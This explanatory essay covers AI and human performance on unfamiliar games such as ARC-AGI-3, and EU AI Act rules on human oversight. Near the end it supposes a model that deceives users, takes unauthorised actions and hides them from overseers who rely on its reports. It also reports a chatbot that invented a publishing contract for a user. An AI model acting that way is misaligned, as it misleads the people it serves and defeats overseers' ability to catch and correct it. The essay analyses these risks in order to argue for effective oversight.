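A fairer test would give trained officers and LLMs the same screens and the same few minutes, with real and false attacks mixed together. The evidence would arrive gradually, as the altitude readings did on the Vincennes, so that researchers could see whose judgments changed and when. Researchers would need to count missed attacks as well as false alarms, because otherwise an officer or LLM that called every warning false might score best.

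## Games whose rules the player must discover

Researchers can give people and AI models an unfamiliar game without explaining the rules or how to win. The player cannot list what might happen, and records of other games help only a little. Researchers can repeat this test hundreds of times, which they could not do with a convincing missile alert. Such games come closest to a controlled trial of radical uncertainty, because everyone starts equally ignorant and researchers can count how many moves each player needs.

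Only the player faces this uncertainty, though, because the designer knows every rule. The player also knows every control. That makes the games easier than dealing with a new disease or a new market, where nobody knows the rules and they may change halfway through.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the original ARC puzzles in 2019. The player studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, launched a successor made of 135 short video games. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing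 moves until the player acts.

One game, known only as tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but nobody tells the player that. A player might find out its rules like this:

1. Press each key once. If one small shape moves and the rest of the screen stays the same, that shape is probably the player's piece.
2. Move the piece around. If it always stops at squares of a certain colour, those squares are probably walls.
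3. Head for anything that looks different from the rest. If the level ends when the piece gets there, that was probably the goal.
4. On a later level, approach any new kind of shape and see whether it blocks the piece, attacks it or does nothing.
5. If some shapes move after every turn, predict where they will go next. If the prediction is wrong, change the rule and try again.

GPT-6 Astra worked in a similar order when testers let it write and run its own code, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It first wrote a program to get through the maze, then added combat and patrols, and checked its predictions against the screen.

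Only moves count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. On each level that it completes, it scores

level score = (median person's moves / model's moves)²

up to a maximum of 115 per cent. If the median person needs 10 moves and the model needs 20, the model scores 25 per cent. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. Later levels carry more weight, and a model that completes four levels of a five-level game cannot score more than 67 per cent for that game. Because of the squaring, low scores look worse than they might. A model that finished every game but took three times as many moves as people would score only 11 per cent.

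The Foundation set the human standard by paying 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Participants had one attempt at each game and the same instructions as the models. About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished it.

The Foundation's statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means each game is solvable, not that a typical person can solve them all. On the 25 public games, the counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. The formula's "median person" is the median of those who completed the level, so people who got stuck don't lower the standard.

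### From half a per cent to 100 per cent

The leading models failed almost completely in March and had caught up by September. The table combines the Foundation's launch scores with later ones from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Results*, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The other set-up uses the developer's own software, and the model also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves.

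| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard set-up | With reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | By March | 0.2% | n/a |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | By March | 0.4% | n/a |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By March | 0.5% | n/a |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

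With its reasoning kept and its effort set to maximum, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 52 per cent fewer on average. The ARC Prize Foundation had expected people to need fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games, and it acknowledges that this did not happen.

People were still far cheaper. That run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while a person cost about $13 per attempted game plus $5 for each success.

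### Practice at Earthborne Rangers

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a player gets through a game the first time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, wanted to know whether models also get better with practice. It chose Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card game about exploring a wilderness. Players get the rulebook but have to discover which strategies work and which achievements earn points.

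In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), models played the opening part of a board game 10 or 30 times. They could take notes, and only the last fifth of their games counted. An experienced person had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. The models scored far lower, and their scores stayed roughly flat however often they played. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher.

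The models' worst tactical mistakes involved fatigue. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. A careful player deals with dangerous animals and obstacles before pursuing an objective, but the models often rushed ahead.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
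| Expert person | 0.6 | about 15 |

The models also experimented too little. Players could choose among 32 basic deck types, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst, yet every model used a single type in at least half of its practice games. An expert's written advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor note-taking was not the models' only problem. A later, more detailed guide helped more.

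The study's expert score came from only one person, its estimates for the models were noisy, and it tested only the first five days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25. Epoch AI also warned that different software might improve the models' play.

Newer models have overtaken the July result. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that 13 people played under conditions close to the models', and the best of them achieved all 21 objectives. Since GPT-6 Astra came out, leading models have on average scored above the median person and have occasionally matched the best human players.

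Astra owed some of its success to a single card that let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page on one of the study's authors, Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts this way. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to test more than whether a model could find one trick. The ban makes sense for a test of all-round learning, but finding the trick was also the kind of discovery these games are supposed to reward. Earlier models had used the card without realizing what it could do, and the best human player had exploited it too.

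Models have also begun to benefit from practice. Epoch AI measures this by comparing a model's best score in the last two of ten games with its best score when it plays only two. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained 2 or 3. The human figures are not quite comparable. People can't unlearn what they have practised, so Epoch AI compared their first two games with their last two, and the players knew that the first two didn't count.

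### What the human lead consisted of

In March, the gap on ARC-AGI-3 looked like strong evidence that people learn faster from a few examples. Part of the gap came from how the Foundation chose the games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", and Epoch AI also looked for a game at which models started out weak. In *momom2's shortform*, momom2 compares the Foundation's headline figures to data selected to give the desired result, and estimates that an average person would score 40 to 80 per cent. Choosing games that confuse people and suit computers could produce a gap in the other direction. But the gap later closed on the same test, which selection cannot explain.

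Poor vision may explain some of the models' low scores. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the games with short strings of text in place of pictures, keeping the logic as close as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 per cent on the original test, needed an average of 29 steps per level on the text versions, compared with 47 for people. But some of the original puzzles were too spatial to copy exactly, so the text versions may have removed difficult reasoning along with the pictures. The Foundation found that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game when researchers gave it better software for managing what it had seen, so it could evidently read that screen well enough. On another game, it scored zero with or without the software.

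There is stronger evidence that memory affects scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. It finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. People remember why they made their last move, so a model that forgets this is at a disadvantage that has little to do with how well it learns. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings like these but not software made specially for the test, which might contain its designers' insights into the games.

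People no longer lead the best models on ARC-AGI-3. If they still led after researchers had allowed for the factors above, the natural explanation would be that people learn faster.

### Wide knowledge or learning during the task

The models may have caught up without getting better at handling unfamiliar situations. The millions of puzzles and games in a model's training data probably included many mazes, guards and patrols, so even a newly invented game may be only slightly new to it. If training keeps getting broader, fewer and fewer situations will be unfamiliar to it. This seriously challenges the stable-world principle, because AI could then do well in a changing world without any special ability to handle uncertainty.

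The Foundation replies that covering more situations in advance differs from adapting to a new one. Practice problems, like simulated futures, leave out situations nobody has imagined. However, a developer can have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times until the real test contains little that the model has not practised. The Foundation suspects that this happened with the earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. For example, Gemini 3 correctly used the test's number codes for colours, such as 3 for green, although the instructions mentioned neither the codes nor the test.

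A model that does well on one kind of unfamiliar problem may do badly on another. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 81.7 per cent on the second set of ARC puzzles, which show all the examples at once, but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

Still, wide knowledge alone cannot explain the best results, because the Foundation tests models on private games that it deliberately makes different from the public ones. A model must therefore discover at least some of the rules as it plays. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that tries a few moves to test an idea about the rules, then records in files which ideas it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It scored 75.56 per cent without any training on the test games. Some of its skill at exploring came from earlier training, as it does for a person who has played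 a lot of video games. Knowing how to investigate an unfamiliar game is a kind of wide knowledge that helps a player adapt.

To separate the two, researchers could wait until the models' training has ended, secretly design games that range from fairly ordinary to very strange, and have people and models play each one repeatedly. If the models depend on wide knowledge, their first scores should fall sharply as the games get stranger, and practice should help them much less than it helps people. If a model started badly at the strangest games but then improved as much per attempt as people do, that would settle the question in AI's favour. Claude Opus 5.5's five extra objectives are an early sign of such learning, though they come from a single game that has been on sale to the public.

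## Legal duties of human oversight and whether people can meet them

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk, although researchers have not settled whether people or AI systems judge better. Oversight means the authority and practical ability to check, stop or change what a system does. A law can give an official this authority, but much of the evidence so far casts doubt on whether officials have the practical ability.

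### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14 of the Act, the company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is not the same as making decisions more accurate. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

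1. Understand what the system can and can't do, well enough to notice when it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check for the police and border authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

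The last two items on the list are powers that an engineer can build in and an employer can grant, but the first three are mental abilities, which no law can grant. The second item requires only that a person be aware of automation bias, and people can be aware of it and still be affected by it.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not change the article's wording.

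| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Classed by its use, such as hiring or policing | From 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market by then | Only after a significant change in design |
| Intended for public authorities, including older systems | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A bank could therefore install a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting these duties, provided nobody significantly changed its design. The same regulation softened a general duty to train staff, so organisations now have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient. The stricter requirement for overseers in Article 26 remains.

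### Ben Green's criticism

Ben Green (not the doctor who studied the Michigan hospital) examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. The AI Act was still a proposal when he wrote, but its Article 14 relies on the same human abilities.

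Some of his evidence concerns people who trust a system too much. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations, a popular remedy, sometimes led people to trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. In one experiment, people who could see how a model worked were worse at spotting its errors. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, even when people are explicitly told to check the system.

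Some evidence suggests that people also overrule systems for bad reasons. American judges often detain defendants whose risk scores support release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The first finding is weaker evidence of this than the second, since a judge may reasonably prefer a stricter cut-off. However, Green notes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and a tenth of the bail judges described earlier improved on their algorithm's decisions. This suggests that people can correct an algorithm's errors, but not reliably.

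Green thinks better training cannot fully solve the problem, for a reason the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave in 1983. An organisation installs an automatic system because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to catch the system's mistakes. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one, especially when nobody can see how the system arrived at the prediction.

Some official guidance makes human oversight even harder. European and British data protection authorities have warned that if people agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions may count as solely automated. Suppose a system gets 980 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer overrides 100 to show independence. At most 20 of those overrides can be correct, so at least 80 will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

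Green also objects that these rules shift blame. Detroit police arrested a man based on a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief, who had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The officers had investigated badly, and the department disciplined two of them, but the officers had not chosen the system.

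Green would require a public agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, and to show by experiment that the intended overseers can do their job. The agency could start with ordinary volunteers, which is cheap, and then test the officials themselves. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology. Councillors may be no better than officials at spotting a wrong prediction, but they wouldn't need that skill to read the test results.

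### When people and AI do better together

An overseer who improves on the system achieves complementarity. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, dated January 2020 to June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with a Hedges' g (the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation) of −0.23. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would score about 2.3 points less.

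Martech Zone, a marketing site, overstates this by reporting that the pair does worse "than either working alone". A pair can do worse than the AI but better than the person, as happened when doctors used an AI model.

In a press release, MIT Sloan (2024), the business school of two of the researchers, reports that combinations of people and AI did better on creative tasks and on tasks where people outperformed AI. They often fell short when the task was to make a decision. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, gives the example of detecting fake reviews. AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, and letting people make the final decision lowered the accuracy.

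Both conditions make sense. Someone who is better at a task than the AI is probably also better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Two parties can divide creative work, with one drafting and the other cutting, but they can't divide a decision to grant or refuse a loan in the same way. An overseer under Article 14 will usually face the least favourable combination of the two conditions, because the job is to check decisions, often those of a system that the organisation bought because it outperforms people.

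The average is out of date and is a poor guide to any particular team. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments used simple systems that predate today's LLMs, and that about 98 per cent of the variation in the results comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance. Better AI may have made complementarity rarer, since people now outperform it on fewer tasks. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, treat collaboration as inevitable and ask how to organise it.

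Part of the difficulty is that people don't know how good the AI is, because models change constantly and people keep using them for new tasks. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse what a perfectly rational person should do in this position. If the person knew exactly how accurate the AI was, any new information from it would help, because they could give it the right weight. Without that knowledge, they might give it too much weight and do worse than if they had ignored it.

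Byun and Wilder then work out when a person can be sure of gaining. It is enough that the AI's estimates have at least some minimum connection with the truth, and that its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the person's. If the errors do tend to go together, a guaranteed gain requires

γ < δ × s

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, and s is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is error. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together.

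Suppose δ is 0.5 and γ is 0.1. If error makes up 40 per cent of the variation in a novice's estimates, the limit is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. γ is below that, so the novice can safely use the AI. For an expert whose share of error is 10 per cent, the limit is 0.05. γ is above that, so the expert can't be sure of gaining. When errors are correlated, it is mainly people who are bad at the task who can safely use AI, and Byun and Wilder see this as a step towards automation.

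They also found that the errors of people and LLMs on real forecasting and social science questions were positively correlated. Telling the LLM to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Their model concerns a person who takes advice from AI, but shared errors also matter when a person checks AI, because an overseer who shares the system's errors will tend to approve them.

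### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Automation bias can cause errors of omission, as when a nurse overlooks a patient who is getting worse because the monitor gave no alarm. It can also cause errors of commission, as when a driver follows the satnav down a road with a "closed" sign. In both cases the person adopts the machine's mistake, even if they would otherwise have judged independently. Green reports that it helps to require people to reach a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation, but this takes time, and organisations often install the system to save time.

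Years of relying on a system may also make people worse at working without it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors whose clinics had begun to use AI routinely. When working without AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of procedures before the change and 22.4 per cent after it.

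Critics of the study point out that the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection. The study also did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they look for growths. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though one would expect both to fall if the doctors had lost skill. An earlier randomised trial found that the same kind of AI did not improve detection, which makes it less clear why doctors would come to depend on it. The study justifies running a better one, but it doesn't establish that AI makes doctors worse.

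Older technologies have had mixed effects on their users' skills. Two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. Autopilots left pilots' manual skills largely intact, but the pilots got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Overseers resemble the pilots more than the pupils, because Article 14 requires them to notice failures and respond.

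Overseers also get little useful practice. Someone who checks 50 decisions a day from a system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time will review about one wrong decision a day, and may never find out which it was. This falls well short of the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs. An organisation could have its staff handle some cases unaided and tell them the results, though this would mean more mistakes in those cases.

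### When imperfect oversight pays

None of this means that an overseer has to judge better than the system to be worth having. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are harmful. An overseer stops 60 of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 490 of the 9,800 sound ones. This is not an impressive performance. The overseer misses 70 per cent of the harmful decisions, and about eight out of nine stops are mistakes. The number of correct decisions falls from 9,800 to

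9,800 + 60 − 490 = 9,370

so the overseer fails the override condition, which counts all errors as equally serious. If instead each harm costs H and each wrongful stop costs W, oversight pays when

60H > 490W, or H > 8.2W (approximately)

An overseer is well worth having if a wrongful stop delays a sound payment by a day and a harmful decision leaves a family without money for a month. But if a wrongful stop denies a patient urgent treatment, the overseer would have to prevent enormous harm to be worth having.

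The overseer's wages raise the threshold a little. Checking 10,000 decisions for five minutes each takes about 833 hours, which costs roughly 33,000 euros at 40 euros an hour. If a wrongful stop costs 1,000 euros, the threshold rises from about 8,200 euros per harm to about 8,700.

The result changes much more if the reviewer's errors match the system's. Suppose 1,000 harmful applications arrive, and the system blocks 800 and lets 200 through. A reviewer working alone would also catch 800. The reviewer will catch about 160 of the remaining 200 if their misses are unrelated to the system's, but none if both miss the same 200. In either case, the reviewer would score 80% when tested alone.

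In the example of 10,000 decisions, the overseer might therefore stop more than 60 harmful decisions or far fewer. The table shows the results if the number of wrongful stops remains at 490.

| Harmful decisions stopped, out of 200 | A harm must cost more than |
|---|---|
| 120, because the overseer notices what the system misses | 4.1 wrongful stops |
| 60 | 8.2 wrongful stops |
| 30 | 16.3 wrongful stops |
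| 10, because the same cases mislead both | 49 wrongful stops |

In the last row the overseer stops 5 per cent of harmful decisions and 5 per cent of sound ones, which is no better than stopping decisions at random. Since Byun and Wilder found that people and LLMs tend to make similar errors, organisations should worry about the lower half of the table. They can move up the table by giving the overseer information that the system lacks. Petrov doubted the satellite warning partly because of what he knew about how a war would begin, which the satellite could not detect. An overseer who only reads the same file as the system has no such advantage.

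People may be more useful operating the stop button than checking each case. If a fault causes 200 harmful decisions over a month and an official notices a surge of complaints after the first 50, switching the system off prevents the other 150. The official only has to count the complaints and be willing to act, not judge any individual case better than the system. This won't help if the harm stays hidden or the first few cases are catastrophic.

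### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Accountability may be one reason to give people the final say even where they do not improve accuracy. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) defines authority as permission to commit an organisation, and accountability as an obligation to explain one's actions to people who can question and evaluate them. A parliament can question a minister and voters can remove one, whereas an AI system can produce an explanation but has no career to lose.

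Hill also describes how a person can be accountable for a decision without knowing what it rests on. Suppose an analyst estimates that a new ferry service will break even if fuel stays cheap. An AI system summarises the estimate accurately, but a manager's briefing leaves out the condition about fuel, and the board approves the service. Nobody has made a glaring mistake, yet the board can't answer for a condition it never saw. Such omissions happened long before AI, but AI can produce more reports and pass them through more stages. Hill has not tested this theory.

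The argument from accountability is strong, but accountability doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The officials who chose the system, tested it and set its limits could answer for the results, as Green recommends. They have more control over those results than a clerk who approves individual decisions.

A second reason concerns whose values count. By the calculation above, oversight is worthwhile if a harm is more than 8.2 times as bad as a wrongful stop, but no forecast can show whether it is. Somebody has to decide how much a month without money matters compared with a day's delay. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, adds that such choices are built into a system before it makes any decision, for example when its designers measure a person's need by predicted cost or merit by a score.

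But a legislature could set these weights once and have a machine apply them. Leaving them to individual overseers makes a person's treatment depend on who is on duty, and the judges who were harsher on Black defendants show the harm this can do. Setting the weights in advance works best when lawmakers can foresee the conflicts, and under radical uncertainty they can't foresee all of them. When a case arises that nobody had in mind, someone must be able to say what the rule is for. That role belongs to a person or body the public has chosen, even if an AI system suggests the answer.

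A third reason for requiring human oversight is consent, since people may accept an unwelcome decision from an official they can argue with, but not from a machine. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". Many laws let people ask for a human review afterwards. Green objects that this relies on people who have already been harmed to complain, and they may not know that they can.

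Consent also means little when what a person agrees to does not exist. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, who showed his poems to a chatbot. It praised them and promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. He agreed at every step and prepared carefully for the meeting to sign it, but the chatbot had invented both the meeting and the contract. Ji thinks debates about oversight focus too much on the professional who operates the system and too little on whether the person affected can understand and contest what is happening.

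Consent does not always favour human authority. A patient who has seen the results of diagnostic trials might prefer the AI system's opinion to the doctor's. Respecting consent would then mean letting the patient choose rather than giving the doctor the final say.

The last reason is doubt about a system's aims. A good record in tests is reassuring only if the system keeps behaving as it did in them. If a model diagnosed patients extremely well, but further tests before its release showed that it sometimes deceived users and took unauthorised actions, its accuracy would be a poor reason to let it make the final decision.

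Here is a rough sum with invented figures. Suppose a human veto makes decisions worse by 1 million euros a year, and a system with the wrong aims would cause 1 billion euros of damage. If the veto would prevent 30 per cent of that damage, it pays when the yearly chance p of such a failure satisfies

p × 0.3 × 1 billion > 1 million, or p > 1/300

For a powerful new model, it would be hard to show that the chance is lower than that. But the 30 per cent is doubtful too. A deceptive system may hide what it is doing, and an overseer who relies on its reports will see nothing wrong. If the veto would prevent only 3 per cent of the damage, p must exceed 1/30.

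A company that finds such faults in testing can avoid much of this problem by holding the model back before any customer depends on it. This is very different from having a clerk approve outputs one by one. But the company would be judging its own product by its own standards, and it would have a commercial interest in the result.

### A decision-maker in name only

All four reasons assume that the person in charge can use their authority in practice. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use the COMPAS score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and a score that does change one has influenced the outcome despite the judge's discretion.

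An overseer in name only may be worse than none, because people may assume that the overseer is catching the system's errors. Without an overseer, the public would probably object to a system that was often wrong, and might force the agency to improve or abandon it. Defenders of the rules can answer that even a weak overseer sometimes stops a disaster. Whether that outweighs the false reassurance depends on how often it happens. An organisation can measure this by mixing decisions known to be harmful with real ones and counting how many of the harmful ones the overseer stops.

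Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but sets no minimum for how many errors they catch. An overseer who stops 60 harmful decisions in 200 could have the same training, authority and stop button as one who stops 10. Organisations whose systems come under the rules in December 2027 can measure before then how many harmful decisions their overseers stop.
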